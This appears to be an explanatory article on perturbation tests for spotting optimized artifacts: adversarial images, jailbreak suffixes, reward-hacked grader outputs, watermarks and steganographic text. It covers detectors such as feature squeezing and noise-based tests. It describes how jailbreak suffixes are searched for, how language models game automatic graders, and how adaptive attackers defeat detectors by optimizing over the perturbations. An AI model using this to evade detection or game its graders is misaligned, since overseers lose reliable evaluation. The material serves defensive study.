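# Fragility under perturbation as a fingerprint of optimized artifacts

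## What a perturbation test is

A perturbation test is a way to judge whether an image, a prompt or a piece of text was produced by a search that raised some score. The tester changes the object slightly, usually at random, and measures how much of the score remains. Much of the early work was on photographs altered to fool a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories such as "tabby cat". Researchers have since tried the test on prompts that make chatbots misbehave, answers that an automatic grader scores highly, and other kinds of text.

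Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested one photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. An attack program had altered its pixels, too faintly for a person to notice, so that the classifier ResNet-50 gave it the wrong label. They added random noise in growing amounts and recorded 100 predictions at each strength. Under very weak noise, ResNet-50 still gave the wrong label. Under somewhat stronger noise it gave the right one, and under strong noise its predictions were scattered over labels that were neither the right one nor the attacker's.

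Random noise carries no information about what a picture shows. Adding it to the altered picture could restore the right label only because the wrong label depended on a precise arrangement of pixels. The noise disrupted that arrangement but left the object recognizable. Unaltered photographs usually keep their labels when a little noise is added, and the test relies on this difference.

### The four steps

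An artifact is any input or output under test, such as an image, a prompt, a response, a program, or a passage of text. The evaluator is whatever assigns the score, such as a classifier or a language model that grades essays. An optimized artifact is one that a search or training process found by increasing some score. The natural baseline is the class of ordinary artifacts that the tester hopes to distinguish it from.

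The tester first makes copies of the artifact x, each with a small change drawn at random from a family T, such as pixel noise, a few swapped characters or a paraphrase. The change should leave the ordinary content intact. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, checked automatically whether each reformatted copy of a response kept its meaning. When copies failed the check, the share of honest responses that their detector wrongly flagged rose from 6.2% to 18.3%.

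Next the evaluator scores the original and all the copies. The tester averages the copies' scores and subtracts the average from the original's score:

D(x) = s(x) − E[s(T(x))]

Here s(x) is the evaluator's score for x, E is the average over the random changes, and D(x) is the score drop. If a classifier gives an altered cat photograph a 0.95 probability of being a desktop computer, and noisy copies of it average 0.30, the score drop is 0.65. A real photograph of a computer might go from 0.95 to 0.93, a drop of 0.02.

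In the last step, the tester runs the same procedure on many natural artifacts, picks a threshold that few of them exceed, and flags anything above it.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, built a complete test of this kind for images. Their score is the classifier's raw output for its chosen label minus its raw output for a rival label, before the outputs are turned into probabilities. They add noise repeatedly and average the drop in this score for each rival. Some pairs of labels are easier to confuse than others (cat and dog, say, compared with cat and truck), so they rescale each drop by the mean and spread measured on natural images. Each pair has its own threshold, set to keep false alarms to about 1%, and the test flags an image if the drop toward any rival exceeds its threshold. The rival that gains the most also serves as a guess at the true label.

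For text, Akter and colleagues subtract the average score of five reformatted versions from the score of the original response, then compare that drop with the drop from changing the content and keeping the format. They chose their threshold using responses that people had already labelled as honest or exploitative. This approach requires examples of exploitative responses, unlike setting a threshold on natural artifacts.

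### Five kinds of artifact and their scores

An adversarial example is a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small crafted change and makes a network give the wrong output. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives a similar definition. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found such images by adjusting the input to maximize the network's prediction error. An attacker's program optimizes the input, and the score is either the classifier's error or its confidence in a wrong label the attacker chose.

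A jailbreak suffix is a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) that an attacker appends to a request so that a language model will answer it despite being trained to refuse. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a search program picks the tokens and scores each candidate suffix by how likely the target model is to respond affirmatively.

Reward-hacked responses can arise without an attacker. Developers often train language models against an automatic grader that stands in for human readers, and a response is reward-hacked when it earns a high grade by exploiting a quirk of the grader without being any better by the readers' standards. The training process does the optimizing, and the grade is the score being optimized. In one pair of summaries from Akter and colleagues, an automatic judge gave 8.2 out of 10 to a repetitive text full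 of bullet points and headers and 8.1 to a clear summary. People gave the repetitive text 5.1 and the clear summary 7.9, a difference the automatic grades didn't show.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a text generator adds to its word choices so that a detector with the key can later recognize the text. The generator's sampling rule raises the detector's score slightly with each word. Steganographic text reads like ordinary prose but hides a message for a recipient who has the decoder. The sender's encoding program, or sometimes a training process, selects wording from which the decoder can recover the message, and the score is how accurately the decoder does so.

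"Optimized" describes watermarked text only loosely, and plain model-written text even more loosely, because neither is produced by searching through finished passages for the one with the best score. A language model samples each next word at random, with likelier words coming up more often, so the resulting text tends to have a high probability under the model. A watermarking rule tilts the sampling toward words that the detector counts.

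### Fragile for which evaluator, under which change

D(x) depends on the artifact, the evaluator and the family of changes. Calling a text or an image fragile therefore means little unless one also names the evaluator and the family of changes.

The result of a perturbation test depends on the evaluator. Szegedy and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool one small network, then fed them to several others. Images that fooled a simple linear classifier every time produced error rates of only 2% to 23% in the other networks. The 23% overstates the effect, because that network already got 21% of the unaltered training digits wrong. If an alteration never fooled a network, there is no inflated score for noise to remove, so the same image can show a large drop on one network and almost none on another. Alterations can transfer much more strongly, though. Larger ones, built against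 a version of the linear classifier trained to keep its weights small, fooled the original version 87% of the time. The evaluator matters for text too. An answer padded with bullet points may lose its advantage on reformatting if the judge rewards layout, but keep its grade if the judge ignores layout.

A perturbation test can use changes other than noise. *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) shows a cat picture that a classifier labeled a desktop computer. Enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 was enough for "tabby cat" to outrank the false label. *Fooling Neural Networks in the Physical World with 3D Adversarial Objects* (labsix, 2017) describes a cat picture classified as guacamole, which a slight rotation corrected. But the change has to disturb whatever the score depends on. Akter and colleagues' reformatting test caught 76% of responses that gamed the judge through layout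 but only 14% of those that did so through confident falsehoods, because removing the headings from a false response doesn't change its claims.

It also matters that the change is random. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019) starts from the observation that natural images withstand random noise even though they lie close to a decision boundary, where the classifier's output changes. The distance to that boundary is the artifact's margin. Roth and colleagues measured it along the shortest path they could find and got an average of 0.27 for natural images and 0.37 for attacked ones. A tester who used the most damaging small change available instead of random noise would therefore find the natural images slightly more fragile.

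The strength of the noise can even reverse the result. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, studied CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with captions. They found that under weak noise, its internal representation of an attacked image moves less than that of a clean one, which they call false stability. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, tested a wider range of noise strengths and found that under stronger noise, the representations of attacked images move much more than those of clean ones. The difference largely disappeared in versions of CLIP trained on attacked images. Both papers measured movement inside the model, which is related to the score drop but not the same. Still, a tester who picks the noise strength without checking it could flag the wrong images.

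### Detecting, disabling and attributing

Perturbation has three uses that are easy to confuse. Detecting means deciding whether an artifact is optimized. Disabling means stopping it from working, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Attributing means showing that an optimizer produced it.

*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) treats detection as a weaker goal than making the classifier robust, but still a useful one. Experiments show that noise can reveal an attack without restoring the correct label. In those of Roth and colleagues, noise raised the probability of the true label but usually didn't make it the top one, which is why they describe noise as a probing instrument. Dziedzic and Krishnan recovered the right label often enough to bring accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs back to about 70%. The results probably differ because Roth and colleagues'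 attacks altered the images more than they needed to. Dziedzic and Krishnan tuned their attacks to alter each picture as little as possible, and they report that the range of noise strengths that restores the label shrinks and finally vanishes as the alteration grows. Roth and colleagues set the same limit on alteration for every image. On average, their attacked images had crossed the decision boundary after 43% of the alteration, and the remaining 57% moved them further past it.

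Noise can disable an attack without a detector. When Malik and colleagues added strong noise to every image before passing it to CLIP, accuracy on attacked images rose from 0.01% to about 60%. Accuracy on clean images fell by roughly ten percentage points because they received the noise too. Adding a detector limits that loss. The team then applied a countermeasure only to images whose representation moved unusually far when test noise was added, which left 90.34% of clean images unchanged.

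Attribution is the most demanding use of the test. Dziedzic and Krishnan argue from their measurements that the sensitivity of adversarial examples arises from the optimization that generates them. Even if optimization often leaves artifacts fragile, a fragile artifact was not necessarily optimized, because some natural artifacts are fragile too. A robust artifact may also have been optimized. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye and Sutskever (2017) made a cat picture that a classifier kept labelling "oil filter" through rescaling, rotation and noise. The score drop measures how an evaluator responds to an artifact now, so a tester needs other evidence as well to infer the artifact's history.

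### Measuring the errors

A test's true positive rate is the share of optimized artifacts it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of natural ones it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a test that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. Roth and colleagues' test had a true positive rate of 99.8% and a false positive rate of 0.8% on ImageNet photographs with the classifier ResNet-101. By contrast, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reports that two detectors that relied on networks trained to recognize attacked images had to flag 40% of natural images to catch 70% of attacked ones.

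Moving the threshold trades one rate against the other. The AUROC is a common summary that doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random optimized artifact scores as more suspicious than a random natural one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It averages over all thresholds, including ones with too many false alarms to be usable, so a test with a good AUROC can still have a poor true positive rate at the strict thresholds that matter in practice. Akter and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.734 for their test and 0.534 for a guess based on length alone. Their comparison of methods lists the same two numbers as F1 scores, a different measure, so one of the labels may be a mistake. They also report precision, the share of flagged responses that were exploitative, which depends on how common such responses are.

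All these rates hold for a particular kind of attacker. An adaptive attacker knows the test and searches for artifacts that also pass it. Carlini and Wagner distinguish attackers who are unaware of the detector, those who know its design, and those who also know its exact parameters. They defeated all ten of the methods they examined by writing the detector into the attack's objective. Against a perturbation test, the natural objective is to raise the average score over the random changes, E[s(T(x))], which the test subtracts. Athalye and Sutskever search for the image that maximizes this average, with the log-probability of the false label as the score. Roth and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own detector, averaging over 100 noisy copies at each step. On small colour images from the CIFAR-10 collection, the true positive rate of their best detector fell from 99.1% to 71.4%, while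 false positives rose from 0.2% to 4.5%.

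## Why optimization can leave an artifact fragile

Optimization can leave an artifact fragile in several ways, though raising a score doesn't do so by itself. A search may stop as soon as the evaluator's verdict changes, which leaves the artifact near the point where the verdict changes back. It may climb to a narrow peak, where almost any change lowers the score. Or it may select artifacts that the evaluator happened to overrate. Any one of these can make an artifact fragile, and each leads to a different prediction about what stronger perturbation will do.

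### Stopping at the boundary

Many attacks on classifiers look for the smallest change to an input that alters its label. Such a search ends just past the decision boundary, because going further would only make the change larger. Noise can therefore push the altered input back across the boundary.

Suppose that the boundary is flat and that the artifact lies a distance m beyond it. The tester adds Gaussian noise, which means adding to every pixel value an independent random number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Movement parallel to a flat boundary never crosses it, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part also follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The verdict therefore flips with probability

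Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose σ is 0.25. If an attack stops at a margin of 0.1, the attacked image loses its false label in about 34% of noisy copies. A natural image with a margin of 0.75 loses its label in about 0.1% of copies, and one with a margin of 1 in about 0.003%. If the score is 1 while the label holds and 0 otherwise, the average score drops by about 0.34 for the attacked image and by almost nothing for the natural ones.

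As many as 66% of the copies keep the false label because the noise moves the image almost entirely parallel to the boundary. Suppose the image has 3,072 pixel values, like those in the CIFAR-10 collection. Noise with σ = 0.25 then moves it a total distance of about σ√3,072, or 13.9, which is 139 times the margin of 0.1. But a random step in a space of d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length along any direction chosen in advance, including the one straight toward the boundary.

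Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that changing a classifier's label by moving an input in a random direction takes about √d times the distance of the shortest route, where d is the number of input dimensions, provided that the decision boundary curves only slightly. For ImageNet photographs, √d is around 400. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including noise that changes only some pixels and noise that is correlated between pixels.

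The 2016 theorem also covers noise that is mostly random. If an attacker can choose the most damaging direction, but only within a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions, the distance needed is about ten times the shortest route, compared with 400 times for fully random noise. Fawzi and colleagues tested the prediction on four image classifiers, using subspaces as small as a hundredth of the full space, and the average distances were within 10% of it. So even a limited search for damaging changes will soon break natural images too.

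The same formula can estimate a margin from an error rate. If a share μ of the noisy copies of a clean image gets a wrong label, a flat boundary must lie at distance −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, which puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23. In three dimensions, typical noise of that strength has length 0.17, so it usually falls short of the nearest error. In 3,072 dimensions, the typical length is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error.

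They compared this estimate with the nearest errors that an attack program could find, for several classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For most images, the distance to the error it found was close to the flat-boundary prediction. For one panda photograph, 0.1% of noisy copies were classified as "miniature poodle". A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. A flat boundary is a reasonable first approximation around natural images, though these results don't show what the boundary looks like from the other side, where the attacked images are.

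Whether the margin is small depends on the attack. Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, measured how steeply a classifier's loss changes as the pixels change. Attacks that minimize the total length of the alteration (L2 attacks) end close to the boundary, where the loss was much steeper than at clean images. Attacks that only cap the change to each pixel (L∞ attacks) usually end far from the boundary, and steepness did not clearly separate their results from clean images.

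Stopping at the boundary also can't explain why the detector of Roth and colleagues works. Their attacked images had slightly larger margins than their natural ones, so if the boundaries were flat, the natural images would have been more fragile. They also averaged raw outputs instead of counting flipped labels. If a raw output changes linearly with the input, symmetric noise raises it as much as it lowers it, so the average drop is zero at any margin.

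If the boundary is flat, the share of noisy copies that return to the right label is Φ(−m/σ), which never reaches one half. However strong the noise is, half of it pushes the image deeper into the wrong region. But in Dziedzic and Krishnan's experiments, noise brought accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs back to about 70%, so the boundary around many of those images must have been curved.

### Curvature

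Near an artifact x, a smooth score is approximately

s(x + δ) ≈ s(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the noise, g is the gradient (the slope of the score along each pixel value) and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which gives the curvature. Symmetric noise makes the slope term average to zero, because every δ is as likely as −δ. In the curvature term, the noise in different pixels is independent, so the products of two different pixels' noise also average to zero. Only the squares remain, each with average σ². This gives

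E[s(x + δ)] − s(x) ≈ (σ²/2)·tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the curvatures over all the dimensions. The score drop D(x) is the same quantity with the sign reversed. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, use this relation to interpret changes in the probability of a passage of text under a language model.

A hill-climbing search that runs to completion stops where no small step raises the score. There, the slopes are zero and no direction curves upward, so the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the curvatures, is negative unless the peak is completely flat. Nobody has selected a natural artifact for being at a peak of this evaluator's score, so its curvatures can be positive in some directions and negative in others, and they may largely cancel.

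As an invented example, take an artifact with 3,072 dimensions, an average curvature of −0.5 per dimension, and noise with σ = 0.05. The trace is −1,536 and σ²/2 is 0.00125, so the score drops by 1.92 on average. The noise in any single dimension lowers the score by only 0.000625 on average, but at a peak the losses in all 3,072 dimensions have the same sign and add up. If the false label led its rival by 1.5 in raw output, the average noisy copy would have lost that lead. A natural artifact with curvature −0.5 in half of its dimensions and +0.5 in the other half would show no average drop.

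In this range the drop grows with the square of the noise strength. Doubling σ to 0.1 would quadruple the drop to 7.68 if the approximation still held. The approximation eventually fails as σ increases, because few peaks keep the same curvature far from the top. A tester can look for this quadratic growth by recording the average raw score at several noise strengths.

The effect of random noise depends on total curvature, while the effect of a worst-case change depends on the most sharply curved direction. This difference is well known from training research on how much a network's loss rises when its weights are changed. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) shows that, for small random changes scaled to the size of each weight, the average rise approaches half the trace of a correspondingly scaled Hessian. The worst-direction measure approaches that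 Hessian's largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature along its steepest direction.

The worst-direction and average-direction measures can differ greatly or not at all. Suppose the invented trace of −1,536 came entirely from one direction. Noise with σ = 0.05 would still lower the score by 1.92 on average, but a single step of length 0.05 along that direction would lower it by the same amount. If the curvature were spread evenly, a step of that length in any direction would lower the score by 0.000625. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (2022) analyzes the extreme case, in which each training example contributes curvature in a single direction. In that case, for changes of a fixed small length, the worst-direction measure equals the average-direction measure multiplied by the number of dimensions.

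These two shapes produce the same average score drop but differ in how much the drop varies from copy to copy. When the curvature is spread evenly, the small losses add up to nearly the same total every time, so almost every copy loses close to 1.92. When all the curvature is in one direction, a copy can lose a great deal or very little, depending on how far the noise moved it in that direction.

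Curvature also explains how noise can restore the right label in more than half of the copies. In another example with invented numbers, the region with the wrong label is a ball of radius 10 in 3,072 dimensions, surrounded by the region with the right label. An attacked image lies 0.3 inside the surface, so it is 9.7 from the centre. Noise with σ = 0.05 has a length of about 2.77, nearly all of it at right angles to the line from the centre to the image. By Pythagoras, a typical noisy copy is √(9.7² + 2.77²), or about 10.09, from the centre, which puts it outside the ball and in the region with the right label.

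About 96% of the copies escape this way. If the boundary were flat and at the same distance of 0.3, only about one in a billion would cross it. The ball's surface curves so slightly that a two-dimensional slice through the ball near the image would show an almost straight line. Moving sideways in any one direction brings the image only slightly closer to the surface, but the noise moves it sideways in thousands of directions at once.

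*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) measured the curvature of real boundaries near 50 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. In ordinarily trained networks, the average curvature at the nearest boundary points tended to be negative, which in the paper's convention means the boundary bends away from the natural image. The correct region therefore partly wraps around an attacked image just across the boundary, as in the ball example. Training on attacked images made the boundaries flatter, which should weaken this source of fragility.

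Paiton and colleagues looked for the nearest boundary in one direction after another, each at right angles to the previous ones, and found that the distance grew smoothly and slowly. Every boundary point also had some directions with positive curvature and some with negative. These findings don't support the idea that adversarial examples sit in thin spikes. They fit a gently bending boundary with a slight surplus of curvature of one sign, which may be enough in thousands of dimensions. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary, not the score on either side of it, but Dziedzic and Krishnan report that a classifier's confidence is also more strongly curved around attacked images.

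Optimization can stop on a slope of the score, before reaching a peak. Many attacks limit how far they can alter the image, and they reach that limit while the score is still rising. The slope then makes the scores of individual perturbed copies vary more, but it adds nothing to the average drop, which depends on the curvature at that point.

### Selection on error

The two derivations so far assume that the score varies smoothly around the artifact. The last cause, regression to the mean, does not require that assumption. An artifact may score highly because it is good or because the evaluator overrated it, and selecting the highest scores favors both. If a perturbation preserves the artifact's quality but gives the evaluator a fresh chance to err, the part of the score due to overrating tends to disappear.

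Write the score as quality plus an independent error, both following bell curves. In an invented example, quality has a variance of 3 and error a variance of 1, so error accounts for a quarter of the total variance of 4. An item chosen because it scores 4 above the mean owes, on average, 3 of those points to quality and 1 to error. When its error is redrawn, the new error averages zero, and the expected score falls by 1. The general rule is

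expected loss = (score − mean) × Var(error) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the equivalent formula for reward models, the automatic graders used in training language models. If the effect described by the formula were the only one, the true quality of the answers would keep rising with the grade, only more slowly. In the paper's experiments, true quality eventually began to fall, so either the errors didn't follow the formula's simple assumptions or optimization also did harm in another way.

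Once a perturbation has fully redrawn the error, repeating it doesn't increase this loss on average. A perturbation that redraws only part of the error leaves some of the luck in place.

All of this can happen even when the evaluator is unbiased. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to get less than the estimate, even if every estimate is right on average. If three options each have a true value of zero and are estimated with an error of standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it due to error.

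The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. In a correction to that paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the expected disappointment for options whose true values are evenly spaced. It is 0.54 at a spacing of 1, 0.21 at a spacing of 2, and 0.07 at a spacing of 3. An earlier simulation error had put the first figure at 0.22.

Regression to the mean doesn't depend on who produced the item. In the example with variances of 3 and 1, a natural item selected for scoring 4 above the mean also loses 1. A tester who compares high-scoring optimized artifacts with average natural ones will therefore see a difference that comes only from the higher scores. To learn anything about optimization, the tester must include natural items with similarly high scores in the baseline.

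A difference remains after such matching only if the search raised error's share of the variance in scores. Suppose the search found a region where quality varies little but the evaluator is often badly wrong, with a variance of 1 for quality and 3 for error. An item scoring 4 above the mean there loses 3 instead of 1. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) describes how an optimizer can end up in such a region. A prediction model can be accurate on almost all of its past data and still be badly wrong about a kind of case that rarely occurred. Those errors hardly affect its average accuracy, but an optimizer looking for the highest prediction can select exactly those cases. Natural artifacts seldom come from such regions, so these errors seldom inflate their scores.

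Researchers can measure the size of the effect by testing each winner on new questions. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of questions. In a preregistered study, the final instruction's score on those questions exceeded its accuracy on new ones by 13 to 20 percentage points when the set had 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. Only the questions changed in this test, but changing them redraws the random error in the score, just as changing the artifact would.

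They also tested the variance formula directly. When the loop used 16 questions, the winning rewrite's lead over the average of its competitors shrank on new questions to between 1% and 51% of what the loop had measured. The formula uses the observed spread of effects and the noise to predict what share of the lead will remain. Across nine settings, its predictions differed from the actual share by 0.034 on average. The bell-curve version was off by 0.064 on average, and it overstated how much would remain when a few rewrites were catastrophically bad.

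An optimization loop can even adopt changes that do harm. Suppose, to adapt one of their calculations with invented numbers, that a change lowers accuracy by 5 points and that the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. The loop accepts the change only if the error adds more than 5 points to the measured accuracy. In those cases the error adds 7.6 points on average, so the change appears to improve accuracy by 2.6 points. A new measurement would, on average, show the 5-point loss.

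A perturbation test can use any of this only if the perturbation changes the error. Reformatting doesn't change a grader's errors about content, which is why it failed to expose most of the confident falsehoods in the tests of Akter and colleagues.

### When none of these causes applies

A search that optimizes the average score over perturbed copies, like Athalye and Sutskever's, works against all the causes of fragility at once. One of these is being too close to the decision boundary. To keep a false label in 99.9% of copies at σ = 0.25, the image must be at least 0.77 from a flat boundary, so the search has to continue well past the point where the label first changes.

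The same objective steers the search away from sharp peaks, because the average score near a peak is roughly the peak's height plus the negative term (σ²/2)·tr(H). In an invented example with the 3,072 dimensions and σ = 0.05 from before, one peak has height 10 and average curvature −0.5, and another has height 9 and average curvature −0.05. An ordinary search selects the first. Under noise, the first averages 8.08 and the second 8.81, so an averaging search selects the lower, wider peak. *How to escape sharp minima with random perturbations* (2023) proves a related result for training, that taking steps based on randomly perturbed points reduces the total curvature of the loss.

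Averaging also reduces the role of luck. If a search scores each candidate in 16 contexts with independent errors, the error variance of 1 in the earlier example falls to 1/16. An item that averages 4 above the mean then loses only about 0.08 on average in a new context, instead of 1. Hu and Tang's experiments show the same tendency. The overstatement fell from 13–20 points to 1–5, though even 256 questions didn't remove it completely. Averaging protects only against the kinds of variation that the search averaged over, so an image that survives pixel noise for this reason may still fail when rotated.

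Some scores are too flat to show a loss. A classifier's probabilities can't exceed 1, and they change very little near that limit. Suppose a classifier has two labels, and noise reduces the false label's lead in raw score by 1.92. If the lead was 1, the label's probability falls from 0.73 to 0.28. If the lead was 12, the probability falls by about 0.00004. The raw outputs would show the same drop in both cases, but many evaluators report only a probability, a label or a grade. In other cases the underlying score is flat. A grader that rewards any sufficiently long answer creates a wide peak, since most rewordings of a long answer are also long.

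Finally, the search may have produced something good. An explanation made clearer by repeated rewriting will usually stay clear when someone changes a few words, so an evaluator that responds to clarity will keep scoring it highly. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that when quality and error both follow bell curves and quality varies more, raising the score also raises quality. It also finds that error makes up more of the score when it tends to rise with quality.

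A search can add less real quality as it goes on. Hu and Tang's experiments started with one-sentence instructions, and on a question-sorting task, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites were real improvements. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites across all their settings improved on the version they were meant to replace.

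## Adversarial images under noise and compression

Researchers first modified adversarial images to make them harmless. In 2016, for example, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy studied how JPEG compression affects these images. To detect adversarial images, a defender has to compare the classifier's output on each image before and after modifying it. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups built detectors that do this.

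### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) built a detector for adversarial images from two methods of simplifying a picture, both of which take little compute. Reducing the colour depth limits each pixel to fewer possible values. Smoothing replaces each pixel with a value computed from its neighbours or from similar patches elsewhere in the picture. Both methods turn many slightly different pictures into the same one, so small alterations tend to disappear.

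Reducing colour depth to three bits, for instance, rounds each pixel value between 0 and 1 to the nearest of eight levels spaced 1/7 apart. If an attack changes a pixel from 0.45 to 0.48, both values round to 3/7 and the change disappears. If it changes a pixel from 0.49 to 0.52, however, the values round to 3/7 and 4/7, and the difference grows from 0.03 to about 0.14. The review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) warns that a poorly designed squeezer can enlarge the change.

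The detector runs the classifier on the original picture and on each simplified version. For each version, it adds up the absolute changes in probability over all labels. Suppose the original gets 0.95 for "desktop computer", 0.03 for "cat" and 0.02 for everything else, and a simplified version gets 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10. The total change is 0.65 + 0.57 + 0.08 = 1.30, out of a possible 2. The detector takes the largest total among the versions and flags the picture if it exceeds a threshold. Each simplification method always gives the same result for the same picture, so one copy per method is enough.

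Using several methods helps because they remove different alterations. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), reducing colour depth worked well against attacks that limit the overall size of the alteration, but less well against attacks that limit how many pixels change. Smoothing worked against this second kind. One smoothing method, the median filter, gives each pixel the middle value of its neighbourhood, which usually removes a single extreme pixel.

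The detection rate varied greatly with the attack. Roth and colleagues quote the best results of Xu's team on CIFAR-10, with fewer than 5% false positives. The detector identified every image made by the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small change to the image that changes its label. It identified only 55% of those made by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the image to raise the classifier's error while keeping the change to each pixel within a fixed limit.

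*A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* reports the opposite order on ImageNet. At a 5% false positive rate, feature squeezing caught 67% of PGD images and 30% of Carlini–Wagner images. When the limit on each pixel's change rose from 0.03 to 0.1, the rates fell to 57% and 1.4%. This version of the Carlini–Wagner attack also worked within a fixed limit and pushed images far past the decision boundary. An attack's name is therefore a poor guide to how fragile its images are, and where the search stops matters more.

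### The direction in which noise moves the scores

In 2019, Roth and colleagues built a test on the direction of the change as well as its size. The earlier layers of a classifier turn a picture x into a list of features, φ(x). The last layer multiplies the features by a set of weights for each label, which gives that label's raw output. When noise η changes the picture, the rival label z gains on the chosen label y by

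(w_z − w_y) · (φ(x + η) − φ(x))

where w_z and w_y are the two labels' weights. This number is large when noise moves the features toward z and away from y. Noise tends to move the features of a natural image in no particular direction, but it tends to move those of an attacked image back toward the true label.

Suppose a classifier labels an attacked cat picture "dog", with raw outputs of 8 for dog, 5 for cat and 1 for truck. Under noise, the outputs average 7, 5.6 and 1.1, so cat has gained 1.6 on dog and truck has gained 1.1. If cat gains an average of 0.4 in natural dog pictures, with a spread of 0.3, its gain here is 4 spreads above normal. If truck's average gain is 0.5, with a spread of 0.4, its gain is only 1.5 spreads above normal. The test can flag the picture and identify "cat" as its likely true label, even though "dog" still has the highest output.

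Several measurements support this account. Adversarial changes to an image moved its features much farther than random noise of similar size did, mostly along the line from the true label's weights to the false label's. Adding noise to an attacked image then moved its features along such lines more than adding noise to a natural image did. Attacked images also lay very close to their originals. On CIFAR-10, the distance to the original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. In slices through the space around an attacked image, the true label's region surrounded the image on average, a shape Roth and colleagues call an adversarial cone.

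Across five ImageNet classifiers, the test caught 99.6% to 99.9% of PGD images, with false positive rates of 0.3% to 1.9%. It did somewhat worse when the attack also minimized the alteration, catching 91.6% of Carlini–Wagner images on one CIFAR-10 network, with 4.8% false positives. The team also trained a second classifier to infer the true label from the pattern of gains. Unlike the detector, this classifier learned from attacked examples. On their best CIFAR-10 network, it raised accuracy on attacked images from 2.6% to 92.7% and left accuracy on clean images almost unchanged, at 96.0%.

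### Resisting noise while lying near other labels

An attacker can defeat a noise check by pushing the image deeper into the false label's region. *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* therefore adds a check for images that lie too deep. Natural images usually keep their label under random noise and also lie near other labels' regions, so the test flags any image that fails either condition.

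The detector takes three measurements. It adds Gaussian noise to the image and sums the changes in the label probabilities, much as in feature squeezing. It then runs an attack on the image toward a randomly chosen label and counts the steps needed to reach it. Finally, it counts the steps needed to reach any label other than the current one. It flags the image if any of the three values is high. The label probabilities of an ordinary attacked image change too much under noise, and an image that the attacker has pushed far enough into the wrong class to resist noise should need too many steps to reach another label.

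The test caught about 98% of attacked ImageNet pictures, with a 5% false-positive rate, when attackers ignored the detector and could change each pixel by at most 0.03. When that limit was 0.1, it caught 90% of PGD images and 57% of Carlini–Wagner images. The noise check took less than a tenth of a second per natural image, but adding the step counts raised the total to about five seconds.

The test also depends on the classifier. The CIFAR-10 network could tolerate noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01, compared with 0.1 for the ImageNet network. Natural CIFAR-10 images also tend to lie farther from other labels, because they have fewer dimensions. The team recommends using the test only where natural images tolerate noise and lie close to other labels.

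Li and colleagues got much weaker results using this test as a baseline for their own detector. On a 20-category subset of ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.79 to 0.91 against attacks that minimize the alteration, but only 0.54 to 0.60 against PGD, which is close to guessing. They used a different classifier, and the cause of the gap is unclear. Anyone applying the test to a new classifier should at least measure the error rates again before relying on it.

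### Size of the change against its kind

By 2020, defenders had tried many kinds of noise and compression. Dziedzic and Krishnan compared six of them under the same conditions. Three added Gaussian, uniform or Laplace noise, which differ in how often large changes occur. The other three compressed the picture by reducing its colours, dropping fine detail, or rebuilding it from its most important components. The PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks altered each picture as little as possible and reduced the classifiers' accuracy to zero.

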